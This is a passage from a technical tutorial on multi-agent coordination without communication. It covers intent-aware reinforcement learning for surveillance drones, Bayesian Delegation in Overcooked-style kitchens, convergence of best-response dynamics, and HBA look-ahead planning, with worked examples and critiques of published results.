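For example, a robot might be watching A with every value at zero, p = 0.73, α = 0.1 and η = 0.01. A person enters A, both robots see the person, and each receives a reward of 1/2. The error is 0.5, so the robot's own value of A rises to 0.05, the weight for "partner also wants A" to 0.037 and the weight for "partner wants B" to 0.014. At this point the robot has learned that sharing a building is good, because it has no other rewards to compare this one with. After it has seen many people alone for a reward of 1 each, its average reward might be 0.7. The same shared sighting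 then gives an error of about −0.2, and the weight for sharing falls more than the other weight, so the robot learns a penalty for crowding by comparing each reward with its average.

In the algorithm as printed, a robot updates its values only when its reward is not zero. This saves a lot of computation, since most moves earn nothing, but it makes r̄ the average reward per rewarded event rather than per minute. If its teammates miss nobody, a robot alone at a quiet building averages 1 per event, the same as a robot alone at a busy building, although the robot at the busy building earns more per hour. The robot also learns only about the goal it holds when somebody enters a building, so an earlier decision that put it in a good position gets no credit.

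Until the robot receives a reward, it keeps its current goal with probability 1/f at each step and otherwise chooses again, so a higher setting of f makes it reconsider more often. During learning, it usually chooses the goal with the highest utility but occasionally tries a random one.

### The surveillance experiment

Qi and Zhu tested the method on the surveillance task with three flying robots. People arrive at random entrances to a simulated town, then either enter a building or leave by another entrance. A robot can watch a building, an entrance or a crossroads, or follow a person. Each robot knows the locations of the buildings, its teammates and any person a teammate sees, but not its teammates' goals. The training town had five buildings, and the test town had four in different places.

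If m robots see a person enter, each of them receives 1/m. If nobody sees it, all three lose 1/3.

The three baselines were random robots, which change to a random goal at intervals; greedy robots, which follow any person they see and otherwise choose at random; and a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of past observations and learns the value of each goal without estimating anyone's intentions. In both learning methods, all three robots shared one learned policy during training. The table gives the percentage of people entering buildings whom at least one robot saw. Each numbered row shows results in the training town after that many rewarded steps, and the last row shows results in the test town.

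| Rewarded steps | Random | Greedy | Recurrent network | Intent-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.7 | 31.4 | 17.3 | 13.8 |
| 200 | 29.7 | 31.4 | 22.9 | 19.1 |
| 300 | 29.7 | 31.4 | 20.8 | 60.3 |
| 500 | 29.7 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 62.4 |
| 1,000 | 29.7 | 31.4 | 23.6 | 59.3 |
| New town | 34.4 | 35.2 | 14.3 | 77.3 |

The intent-aware robots performed worse than random ones for the first 200 updates and about twice as well after 300. They learned to watch buildings instead of following people, to avoid buildings that a teammate was going to, and to prefer buildings that a person was approaching. In one recorded run, all three robots set off for the farthest building, each having estimated that the others were unlikely to choose it. They noticed the conflict on the way and, after changing goals several times, ended up at three different buildings.

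These results are less impressive than they look beside the baselines. Three robots parked at three of five equally popular buildings would see 60 percent of the people, and at three of four they would see 75 percent. Assigning each robot a building before take-off could therefore produce almost exactly the reported results. Qi and Zhu say the method reached the global optimum after 300 updates, but robots that predicted where people were going could in principle do better than 60 percent by moving to meet them. The capture rates give no sign that the robots in the experiment did this, even though the learned weights favour it.

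The robots did split up without communicating, in a town they had never seen. The network failed to do this, but it also lacked the simple structure of the weighted sum and the sharing by type, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference is due to estimating intentions.

In *An Intention-Aware Agent Framework for Multi-Agent Decentralized Partially Observable Environments*, Trivedi and Huber (2025) made a more direct comparison between agents that estimate their partner's intention and equivalent agents that don't. Each agent sees only part of the world, may hold different beliefs about it from its partner, and usually can't see its partner's position or actions. It infers these from changes in the environment, such as an object having moved, and uses them to estimate the partner's intention. The estimate then becomes an input to reinforcement learning. In a simple task where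 agents manipulate objects together, agents with these estimates learned the best strategies faster and more stably than those without them. This supports the idea that the estimates themselves help, at least with learning speed. Trivedi and Huber describe the experiments as initial, and the task is small and easy enough that both kinds of agent can eventually learn good strategies.

### Rewarding one robot or the whole team

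Qi and Zhu also found that rewarding only the robots that saw a person worked better than rewarding the whole team. With a team reward, a robot hovering over an empty street gets the same reward as the one that saw somebody, so its bad choice looks good. They report that cooperation might not emerge at all with a team reward.

Individual rewards have a different weakness, which can appear when some buildings are busier than others. Suppose two robots patrol a town where four people an hour enter building A and one enters building B. If both robots watch A, each earns 4 × 1/2 for the people they both see and loses 1/2 for the person they both miss, for a total of 1.5 an hour. A robot that moved to B would earn only 1, so both stay at A and nobody watches B, although the team would earn 5 an hour instead of 3 by splitting up. Rewarding each robot only for people no other robot saw would fix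 this example, because the second robot at A would earn nothing for staying.

### What a sum of pairs cannot express

Each influence weight relates the planner to one other agent. The combined effect of two other agents is always calculated as the sum of their separate effects, which is badly wrong for some tasks.

Imagine a table that takes exactly two robots to carry. The planner is deciding whether to go and help, and two other robots might also come. Its help is worth 1 if exactly one of them comes. If neither comes, the planner can't lift the table, and if both come, the planner only gets in the way. Let v be the own value of helping, and a and b the weights for the two others:

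| Who else comes | True value | Value in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | v |
| Only the first | 1 | v + a |
| Only the second | 1 | v + b |
| Both | 0 | v + a + b |

The top row requires v = 0, so the next two require a = 1 and b = 1. The bottom row then comes to 2 instead of 0, so no choice of numbers fits every row.

If all four cases are equally common, the best fit for the sum has v at 0.5 and both weights at zero. The planner would then value helping at 0.5 whatever the others intend. The right goal depends entirely on what the other robots intend, but an engineer reading the weights would conclude that those robots have no effect on it.

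One remedy is to add a weight for the event that both come. In this example, a value of −2 makes all four rows correct. But with nine other agents and five goals, each of the planner's goals needs 45 weights for single intentions and another 900 for pairs. The planner also needs the probability that both come, which the separate probabilities don't determine. If each of the others comes half the time, they might take turns, so that exactly one always comes, or they might travel together, so that either both come or neither does. Helping is worth 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, but the separate probabilities are 0.5 in both.

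Qi and Zhu defend the sum by noting that their value function, like the optimal one in a POMDP, is piecewise linear and convex, meaning that its graph consists of flat pieces joined into a bowl. But the POMDP result concerns beliefs about the complete state, which would include every combination of intentions, whereas the sum uses only the separate probabilities of the intentions. Two functions can also share this shape and still differ greatly in value.

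Another option is to simulate outcomes instead of using the formula. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) describes a planner that infers the other agents' goals, predicts their actions from those goals and then searches for its best response by simulation. A simulation can show directly that three robots would crowd round the table, but the planner has to run many simulations before each decision.

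### When stable choices are an equilibrium

Qi and Zhu argue that once the agents stop changing their goals, they must be in a Nash equilibrium, because each is choosing a best response to its belief about the others. This holds only if the beliefs are right. Suppose both robots are watching A from opposite sides, and neither can see the other. Each thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other is there, so each values A at 0.94 and B at 0.26, and neither moves. Their goals are stable, but each robot is getting 0.4 and could get 0.8 by leaving. In the surveillance experiment the robots always knew each other's positions, so such a mistake would not have lasted long. The learned values also have to be right, since a robot with the wrong weights can choose badly even when its beliefs about its partner are correct.

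Correct beliefs don't guarantee stability either. Two robots that both know they are at A may keep switching buildings at the same moment, like Qi and Zhu's two agents at the bridge.

This is what usually happens in a large class of two-player games. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) studies players who all switch at once to the best response to everyone's previous choice. In a potential game, when one player switches alone, a single function of everyone's choices, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. The paper assigns the potential random values and proves that, if two players have enough options, they almost always end up alternating between two combinations of choices. With 95 percent probability, this takes at most ten steps. While alternating, the players are always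 one player's switch away from an equilibrium. If they alternate between (A, A) and (B, B), then (A, B) and (B, A) are both equilibria, but the players reach neither because they both switch at once.

With three or more players, simulations usually settled at an equilibrium, and more reliably when each player had more options. This result is encouraging for teams of robots, but it depends on random payoffs, which make exact ties impossible. If three identical robots are at one of three identical buildings, the other two buildings are equally good choices. If the robots all break the tie in the same way, they will travel round the town together indefinitely. In the surveillance experiment, the three robots did initially head for the same building.

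### Breaking the deadlock with random delays

In Qi and Zhu's solution, each agent keeps its previous choice with probability λ. If both robots are at A, the probability that exactly one of them leaves is 2λ(1 − λ). With λ = 0.5 this is one half, so the deadlock lasts two rounds on average. With λ = 0.1 or λ = 0.9 it is 0.18, and the deadlock lasts between five and six rounds on average, because the robots usually both move when λ is low and both stay when it is high. In the surveillance algorithm λ is 1/f, but only while no rewards arrive. When someone enters a building unseen, all the robots are penalised and choose again at the same time, which can start a new conflict.

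*Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) describes when random delays are certain to work. In this version, an agent that is already making a best response keeps its choice. Any other agent keeps its choice with a fixed probability and otherwise switches to a best response. The agents reach an equilibrium with probability 1 if the game is weakly acyclic, which means that from any combination of choices, some series of improvements by one agent at a time leads to an equilibrium. Such games can contain cycles, but because the delays are random, there is always some chance that the agents will move one at a time along a path to an equilibrium, and given enough time they will.

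After settling, the robots in the surveillance experiment sometimes moved to another unwatched building of equal value. With three robots and five buildings, two robots could pick the same empty building and have to resolve the conflict again. Arslan and Yüksel's rule prevents this.

The restriction to pairs is useful because, if the agents' values follow the weighted sum and the influences are mutual, the game has a potential. Mutual influence means, for example, that sharing A lowers both robots' payoffs by the same amount. The potential is the sum of every agent's own value for its goal and one influence term for each pair of agents. For the two robots, it is 1.4 when both watch A, 1.0 when both watch B and 1.8 when they split up. A robot that improves its own payoff always raises the potential, so with correct beliefs and random delays the robots must eventually split up. *Independent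 Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games* (2016) studies potential games of this kind, in which players interact with their neighbours and decide independently when to revise.

Influences are often not mutual. Suppose a guard robot wants to be in the same building as a burglar, while the burglar wants to be in the other one. If the burglar is in building B, the guard goes there, the burglar leaves for building A, the guard follows, and the cycle repeats. No combination of choices satisfies both, so no delay can stop the chase. According to *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024), weakly acyclic games are the largest class in which this type of randomised revision is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

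Agents could also take turns. This works immediately for the two robots at A, since the first to move goes to B and the second has no reason to follow. But the agents have to agree on an order, and in larger games a fixed order can keep them from reaching an equilibrium. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (2021) compares fixed and random orders in games with random payoffs. As the number of players or options grows, the share of games in which a fixed order leads to an equilibrium where nobody randomises falls to zero. Among games that have such an equilibrium, the share in which a random order reaches one approaches 100 percent when there are more than two players.

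If the agents can communicate, they can resolve the conflict before anyone moves. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) presents a method for robots planning paths around each other. Each robot starts with a random tentative intention, sends it to its neighbours, and revises it in light of theirs. The robots repeat this exchange for several rounds before committing to a move. Like random delays, the random initial intentions stop identical robots from making identical choices, but no robot has to fly to the wrong building first.

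### Whether the learning converges

We have assumed so far that the agents know what each goal is worth. Qi and Zhu also say that learning these values with their method is "guaranteed to converge", but the known guarantees are much narrower than this suggests. They base the claim on the fact that algorithms that learn a weighted sum are known to converge in various settings.

The simplest case is a single agent that keeps its policy fixed and only learns how good that policy is. Even here, earlier convergence proofs for average rewards needed a learning rate that depended on how often the agent had visited each state, which practitioners don't use. *Almost Sure Convergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning* (Blaser, Wang and Zhang, 2026) removed this condition for an agent that evaluates the policy it is following. The proof covers agents that store a separate value for every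 state, so it does not extend to a weighted sum of probabilities.

Sarsa also changes the policy while it learns, which makes convergence harder. Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, explain that the weights can "chatter", meaning they stay within bounds but never settle, even if the learning rate shrinks over time. This can happen when the experience gathered under each of two policies makes the other look better. Researchers have observed chattering since 1996.

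Proofs that the weights settle at one point require the policy to change only gradually as the weights change. Zhang and colleagues show that this requirement can force the agent to behave almost at random. But a robot that nearly always takes its highest-valued goal may go to a different building after a tiny change in the weights. For such abrupt policies, Zhang and colleagues prove the weaker result that the weights end up in a limited region, provided that rewards are discounted and the algorithm caps the size of the weights.

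Qi and Zhu's method departs further from the assumptions of these proofs in two ways. It skips the update when there is no reward, whereas the proofs assume an update at every step. And if a robot uses its own valuation of the goals as its prior for what others want, the probabilities in the sum change with the weights, so the utility is no longer linear in the weights.

The hardest case is when several agents learn at once. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) explains that a learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem only while the other agents keep their policies fixed. If they are learning too, the value of watching A keeps changing as they learn to avoid it or crowd into it. In 2015, Arslan and Yüksel wrote that there were no theoretical results on what happens when each agent runs standard Q-learning, a close relative of Sarsa, and ignores the others.

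They then designed a learning algorithm that does converge to an equilibrium in weakly acyclic games, including all tasks where the agents share one objective. Each agent learns which of its policies are close to best responses and switches between them with the random delays described above. But every agent has to see the full state and store a separate value for every combination of state and action, and robots that guess each other's intentions and learn a short list of weights do neither.

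In the surveillance task, learning does seem to have settled. Capture rates stayed close to 60 percent between 300 and 1,000 updates, and Qi and Zhu got similar results from random starting weights and from a version of Sarsa that looks five steps ahead. The three robots shared one set of weights during training, so each learned alongside copies of itself. The experiment did not test what happens when agents with different values or learning methods adapt to each other.

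## Dividing and sharing sub-tasks without communication

*Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian Delegation, which keeps a probability for every complete division of the work, including divisions in which several agents work on the same sub-task. A separate probability for each agent is not always enough, as the example of the table that takes exactly two robots to carry showed.

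The setting is a simulated kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*. Agents move around a grid, carry one object at a time and try to deliver a dish in as few steps as possible. Each sub-task brings two things together, such as a tomato and a knife, or a full plate and the delivery point. All the agents know the recipe, see the whole kitchen and share one reward, but they cannot communicate.

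### Task allocations

A task allocation assigns each agent to one sub-task. If two agents have to chop a tomato and a lettuce, there are four allocations: they can split the work in either of two ways, both chop the tomato, or both chop the lettuce. With k sub-tasks and n agents there are kⁿ allocations, so five sub-tasks and three agents give 125.

The planner includes itself in the allocation. It estimates its own part using only what everyone can see, ignoring what it privately intended a moment ago. This helps the agents settle on the same allocation, because they all see the same history and agents doing the same calculation from it tend to reach similar beliefs.

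The calculation starts by ruling out allocations that contain an impossible sub-task. Nobody can put chopped tomato on a plate before someone has chopped it. The remaining allocations get a prior that favours quick work:

P(allocation) ∝ Σ 1 / V(T)

Here V(T) is roughly the estimated number of steps needed to finish sub-task T, and the sum covers the sub-tasks in the allocation. Suppose the planner could chop the tomato in 4 steps and the partner could chop the lettuce in 5, while swapping the tasks would take each of them 10. The first split has a weight of 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.45, and the swapped one has 0.2. But the split that finishes soonest doesn't always get the highest weight. Sub-tasks of 2 and 20 steps have a combined weight of 0.55, while two of 5 steps have 0.4, even though agents working in parallel would finish the second pair in a quarter of the time.

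The planner then updates the probabilities after every step:

P(allocation | history) ∝ P(allocation) × Π P(agent's action | agent's sub-task)

The product covers every agent and every step so far, and each factor is the usual softmax, with β = 1.3. In these kitchens a step costs 1, plus 0.1 if the agent moves, so a step in the wrong direction wastes 2.2, counting the step back. If the tomato and the lettuce lie in opposite directions, an agent assigned to the tomato is therefore e^(1.3 × 2.2), or about 17, times as likely to step towards it as an agent assigned to the lettuce. The table shows how much a single step can change the belief, starting from an illustrative prior:

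| Allocation | Prior | Planner steps towards tomato, partner towards lettuce | Both step towards tomato |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner on tomato, partner on lettuce | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Planner on lettuce, partner on tomato | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Both on tomato | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| Both on lettuce | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

If the agents head for different ingredients, one step is almost enough to show who is preparing which. If they both head for the tomato, they both conclude that they are preparing it together. The job needs only one cook, but this conclusion may do little harm. Moving is penalized, so in the best joint plan an agent with nothing to contribute stands still and leaves the tomato to the other.

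Whenever someone finishes a sub-task or a new one becomes possible, the agents discard their beliefs and compute a new prior. This stops old evidence from making them overconfident, but they also forget what they have learned about each other's habits. The agent in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) keeps some of this information. It counts the skills its partner has used so far and builds the next prior from the counts, so it expects a partner that has mostly washed dishes to wash more.

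### Working apart and working together

At each step, the planner adopts the most likely allocation of sub-tasks and plans its next move based on it. How it plans depends on whether it shares its sub-task with another agent.

If the partner has a different sub-task, the main risk is that the two agents get in each other's way. The planner predicts how the partner would do its sub-task if everyone else stood still, treats those moves as part of how the kitchen changes, and finds its own best route. In a narrow passage, for example, it can wait for the partner to come through. This is one level of reasoning about others. A later section covers deeper levels.

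If two agents share a sub-task, each plans as if a central controller moved them both. Each agent can move in four directions or stay still, so the controller chooses from 25 joint moves. Each agent works out the best joint plan and carries out only its own part. In a kitchen where a counter completely separates the two agents, this leads them to pass food across the counter, although passing is not a listed sub-task.

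Each agent computes the joint plan separately, using a partly random search, so the two plans may not match. One agent might leave the tomato at the left end of the counter while the other waits at the right. According to *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), many different joint plans in *Overcooked* score about equally well, so success depends on shared conventions as well as on what each agent can do.

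### Three ways to make a salad

The salad recipe requires chopped tomato and chopped lettuce on one plate. At first only the two chopping sub-tasks are possible, and the agents can split them. Once both ingredients are ready, there are three ways to continue:

- Combine the tomato and lettuce, then put them on the plate.
- Put the lettuce on the plate, then add the tomato.
- Put the tomato on the plate, then add the lettuce.

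Three sub-tasks are now possible as a first move, so two agents have nine possible allocations. But with one tomato, one lettuce and one plate, any two of these sub-tasks share an object. If one agent tries to plate the lettuce while the other tries to combine it with the tomato, they compete for the lettuce. They have to agree on an order, and the recipe gives no reason to prefer one.

Agents that don't learn from each other often get stuck when one holds the plate, the other holds the lettuce, and each needs the other to put its object down. Agents using Bayesian Delegation can get out of this because an agent will yield if doing so advances one of the sub-tasks. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, both agents initially considered plating the lettuce first, but instead plated the tomato and then added the lettuce. In other runs, the agents used different orders.

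### How much comes from the prior and how much from updating

Wang and colleagues tested the method in nine settings, combining three recipes with three kitchens, with 20 random seeds for each. The kitchens were open, partly divided with a narrow passage, or fully divided. A run ended when the agents delivered the food or after 100 steps. In the first experiment, all the agents in a team used the same method. Bayesian Delegation was compared with four alternatives:

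| Method | Steps, two agents | Sub-tasks completed | Steps, three agents | Sub-tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 98% | 34.5 | 96% |
| Fixed beliefs: never updates the prior | 37.6 | 95% | 41.3 | 92% |
| Uniform prior: starts with all possible allocations equally likely | 50.4 | 94% | 56.8 | 91% |
| Divide and conquer: never shares a sub-task | 71.6 | 61% | 67.2 | 67% |
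| Greedy: does whatever it can finish soonest, ignoring the others | 71.1 | 57% | 75.9 | 62% |

Bayesian Delegation took half as many steps as the greedy method, but inferring intentions from behaviour accounts for little of that difference. With two agents, removing this inference added only 2.3 steps, about one standard error, while removing the informative prior added 15. The prior already reflects where each agent is standing, which in a small kitchen often determines who should do what. With three agents, inference from behaviour saved 6.8 steps, a clearer benefit, and the prior saved 22.

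The averages also don't show the cases where updating beliefs matters most. Teams with fixed beliefs had particular trouble making salad in the fully divided kitchen, where neither agent can do every sub-task alone and both have to follow the same order. Agents that disagreed at the start had no way to recover.

The large gap between Bayesian Delegation and the bottom two methods is partly due to the fully divided kitchen. Agents that cannot represent a shared sub-task don't pass food across the counter, so they fail there however well they predict each other. If every greedy run in that kitchen lasted the full 100 steps, it contributed 33 of the 71 steps in the greedy average, and the greedy agents averaged about 57 steps in the other two kitchens.

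With a third agent, Bayesian Delegation finished less than one step sooner, while most of the alternatives became slower as the kitchen grew more crowded. Divide and conquer also got slightly faster, but it was still much slower than Bayesian Delegation.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues paired agents that used different methods and had never worked together. The table shows the average number of steps for each method across its four unfamiliar partners:

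| Method | Steps with other kinds of partner |
|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 48.3 |
| Uniform prior | 48.8 |
| Fixed beliefs | 50.0 |
| Divide and conquer | 62.5 |
| Greedy | 63.4 |

Bayesian Delegation ranked first, but it beat the uniform prior by only about half a step, less than the standard error. Two agents with uniform priors needed about 50 steps, while a uniform-prior agent paired with a Bayesian Delegation agent needed 36.6. One agent with a sensible prior therefore seems to be enough, because the other can infer the plan from its movements. Greedy partners were harder to help. A Bayesian Delegation agent and a greedy agent took 58.9 steps, better than two greedy agents but far worse than two Bayesian Delegation agents. All the partners were simple programs built for the same kitchens, so these results offer little evidence about working with people.

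The third experiment compared the method's inferences with people's. Wang and colleagues recruited 60 people online and kept the 45 who understood the instructions. Each watched six scenes of two agents cooking and made 51 judgments about how likely the agents were to be working on particular sub-tasks. In one scene, an agent puts a chopped tomato on the counter, which could be to pass it on for plating or to free its hands to chop the lettuce. A few steps later, plating looks more likely.

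The beliefs of Bayesian Delegation correlated better with people's average judgments than the beliefs of any of the four alternatives did. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in the journal version of *Too Many Cooks* that in some scenes it was much more confident than people were but favoured the same allocation. They chose β to fit the same judgments, which makes the test somewhat easier. The participants only watched, so the experiment does not show that people find these agents good to cook with.

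### Acting on the likeliest allocation

The planner acts on the single likeliest allocation, however uncertain it is. Suppose it gives these probabilities to three allocations:

| Planner's part | Partner's part | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | Lettuce | 0.40 |
| Lettuce | Tomato | 0.35 |
| Lettuce | Lettuce | 0.25 |

The agent will go to the tomato, although allocations that assign it to the lettuce have a combined probability of 0.60. It also ignores the consequences of being wrong, which a planner that maximised expected utility would weigh. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this with a planner that averages over the other agent's likely policies instead of adopting only the likeliest. The planner was tested in simulations of collision avoidance and foraging, also without communication.

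Acting on an early guess about a partner's goal can waste steps when many goals begin the same way. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, adapted Bayesian Delegation to a simulated task in which a robot and a person take turns cooking one of 30 dishes, and only the person knows which. A correct sequence took 18.7 steps on average. The pair needed 11.0 extra steps when the robot used Bayesian Delegation, compared with 0.70 when it chose actions to draw out the person's goal. In a demonstration with a physical robot making a kale and tomato smoothie with a person, the robot using Bayesian Delegation put the tomato in a pan instead of the blender and fetched unneeded lettuce.

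This problem is harder than the original, in which every agent knows the recipe. Ghose and colleagues also made the agents take turns instead of moving simultaneously, removed shared sub-tasks and estimated the goal with a neural network. Their result is better evidence about how much committing to an uncertain guess hurts performance than about how well Bayesian Delegation works in the original kitchens.

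One advantage of committing to an allocation is that the belief directly determines the planner's own part. Agents built on language models often estimate what a partner is doing and choose their response in separate steps, and the second can fail even when the first succeeds. Goel and colleagues compared two such agents in a cooking game. Both identified the partner's current skill correctly almost 80 percent of the time in an open kitchen. The agent that only received this information as context had a correct estimate but chose a duplicate or otherwise unhelpful skill in 41 percent of decisions. The other agent, which also replanned when the partner contradicted its estimate, made this error in 20 percent.

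The improvement was much smaller, from 47 to 42 percent, in a kitchen where the agents had to cooperate. Both agents scored close to zero there, so better timing did not make up for poor planning of shared work.

### Finished parts and hidden kitchens

An agent using Bayesian Delegation can't tell when it has finished its part of a shared sub-task. Suppose one agent has to pass a lettuce and a tomato across the counter for the other to chop. After passing the lettuce, it could fetch the tomato, but it remains assigned to the lettuce until its partner has chopped it. Agents also can't prepare for sub-tasks that are not yet possible, because allocations of those sub-tasks have a probability of zero.

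*Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) addresses the second problem with agents that use a language model to anticipate upcoming tasks and a separate model to predict their teammates' actions. Removing the predictions made the team slower because agents sometimes duplicated a teammate's work. Removing the anticipation slowed it further. This suggests that anticipating tasks is valuable, but doing so doesn't let an agent recognise that its own part is done.

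Bayesian Delegation also assumes that every agent sees everything and that the list of tasks is fixed from the start. *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (Groholski, Gu and Gopalan, 2026) drops both assumptions. New orders arrive while the agents are cooking, and in half of the tests each agent sees only its own side of the kitchen and a shared counter, so the planner also keeps beliefs about the hidden side. For example, if a chopped tomato appears on the counter, the planner infers that the partner has a knife.

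When the planner is too uncertain about how the sub-tasks are allocated, it tells its partner what it thinks each agent is doing. It measures this uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all allocations are equally likely, and sends the message when entropy reaches 70 percent of its maximum. If there are four possible allocations and three are equally likely, this happens when the probability of the fourth falls to about 68 percent. The partner treats the message as evidence, alongside the actions it has seen.

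When the agents could see the whole kitchen, messages made little difference, because the agents could already tell from each other's actions who was doing what. With part of the kitchen hidden, agents that could not send messages took 18 more steps on average. So inferring intent from behaviour can replace communication only if the planner can see enough of that behaviour. The tests were small, with two layouts and six runs for each condition. Agents could also send messages without penalty, and every message arrived.

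In *RecBayes* (2025), an agent with limited visibility joins an existing team and, without exchanging messages, uses Bayes' rule to work out which of a known set of team and task combinations it is facing. This is useful when the team is of a familiar kind, but the set has to include the actual combination.

### Roles and conventions

Six agents with five possible sub-tasks can be allocated in 15,625 ways, and the planner has to update every allocation at each step. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger groups will need less flexible arrangements, such as hierarchies, norms and conventions. If fixed roles limit each of the six agents to two of the five sub-tasks, 64 allocations remain.

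Roles don't suit every task, however. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, predict when they help by adapting Amdahl's law, a formula for how much faster a program runs on several processors. For a second agent, the speed-up from doing the whole task in parallel is

S = 1 / Σ (fᵢ / sᵢ)

where fᵢ is the share of time that sub-task i takes, and sᵢ is 2 if two agents can do it at once and 1 if they can't. If half the work has to go through a single pot, S = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/2) = 1.33. With a second pot and no other bottleneck it would be 2, so each agent could simply make its own soup. When S is low, the agents should specialise, with one filling the pot while the other fetches bowls and serves.

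In Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiments, trained agents did specialise more at lower values of S. In larger kitchens, though, they tended to specialise even when working independently would have been faster. Specialisation that emerges from training therefore does not prove that the task needs it.

Conventions that agents develop in training also tend not to transfer to strangers. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes agents that played with copies of themselves and learned to put an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal. The signal meant nothing to unfamiliar partners, and the agents stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. One remedy is to design agents around sub-tasks that people would also recognise. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) trains one part of an agent to choose among such sub-tasks and another part to carry them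 out.

Identical agents especially need a way to tell themselves apart. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of copies of one language model that had to collect eight targets within ten steps. Some targets required exactly one agent and others required both at once. The agents chose simultaneously and could not communicate. If two agents draw independently from the same distribution over eight targets, they choose different ones at most 7/8 of the time. The chance that they split all eight targets in four steps without a collision is at most 27 percent.

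Labelling the agents "Leader" and "Follower" did not help by itself, because the labels don't determine which agent takes which targets. Asking each agent to predict its partner and respond gave a success rate of 71.1 percent. The agents most needed accurate predictions when they had to split up, but those predictions were only about 30 percent accurate, compared with over 90 percent when they had to meet at a target.

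In Yuan and colleagues' alternative, each agent works out from the scene whether a target needs one agent or both, then uses its label, Leader or Follower, to find its share. For instance, the Leader could take targets from the top of the list and the Follower from the bottom. This raised the success rate to 99.6 percent without either agent predicting its partner. The method relies on both agents deriving the same division. Copies of one model do this readily, but agents that reason differently may not, and then each has to go back to watching what the other does.

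## Planning several steps ahead against a set of possible behaviours

Watching another agent takes time, so a planner has to decide whether to commit to a goal now or watch longer. A planner that picks the best goal for its current belief doesn't weigh this choice, because it ignores that its belief will soon change. Looking ahead means working out what the planner might learn, what it would then do, and how much better off it would be.

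### What waiting is worth

In the two-robot example with an even prior, committing now is worth 0.70, the value of going to A. If the planner could learn the partner's goal first, it would always take the other building and get 0.8 or 1.0 with equal probability, which averages 0.90. Knowing the goal is therefore worth 0.20.

A single step by the partner reveals less. At β = 1, half the time the partner steps towards A, the probability that it wants A rises to 0.73, and the planner goes to B for 0.64. The other half of the time the partner steps towards B, and the planner goes to A for 0.84. The average is 0.74, so waiting for one step pays only if the delay costs less than 0.04. The table gives the planner's expected payoff before any cost of waiting:

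| What the planner sees before choosing | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| One step | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Two steps | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| The partner's goal | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At β = 0.5, the information from one step has no value, because it moves the belief only to 0.62 or 0.38, and the planner would go to A in both cases. Information has value only if it could change the planner's choice, which here takes two steps in the same direction.

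The planner can decide after each step whether to keep waiting. At β = 1, if the partner's first step is towards B, the planner should leave for A at once, since no second step could change its choice. If the first step is towards A, watching a second step is worth another 0.08. This plan waits 1.5 steps on average and earns the same 0.78 as always watching two steps, so it is better than committing immediately whenever the penalty per step is below 0.052. If the penalty is 0.045, a planner that considers only one step of waiting will commit immediately, while one that looks two steps ahead will wait and do slightly better.

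*POMCoP* (Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez) applies this reasoning to computer-controlled sidekicks in cooperative games. A sidekick can ask the player a question or wait until the player's behaviour makes the goal clear. Waiting only helps if the partner moves, so two robots that both wait to watch each other learn nothing about each other's goals.

### Weighing every future course of play

*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht, 2015) describes a general algorithm for this kind of planning, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). HBA combines Harsanyi's types with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a decision in terms of the best decision that can follow it. "Ad hoc" means the agents have made no arrangements beforehand.

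HBA starts with a list of types for each of the other agents. A type can be any program that takes the history of play and returns a probability for each possible next action, so the list can include agents that learn or hold grudges. An engineer can write the types by hand, generate them from the task or extract them from data. The planner updates its belief over the types as it observes actions, and values each of its own actions a after a history h. With one partner, the formula is

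E(a | h) = Σ P(type | h) × P(b | h, type) × Q(a, b | h)

where the sum covers every type and every action b that the partner might take. The value of a pair of actions is

Q(a, b | h) = r + γ × max E(a′ | h′)

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, h′ is the history with a and b added, and the maximum is over the planner's next actions a′. If the outcome of the two actions is random, the planner averages over the possible next states.

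The second formula refers back to the first with a longer history, so together they cover every possible course of play. In each imagined future, the planner uses the belief it would hold by then, not its current one. For the two robots, this calculation gave 0.74 for waiting one step.

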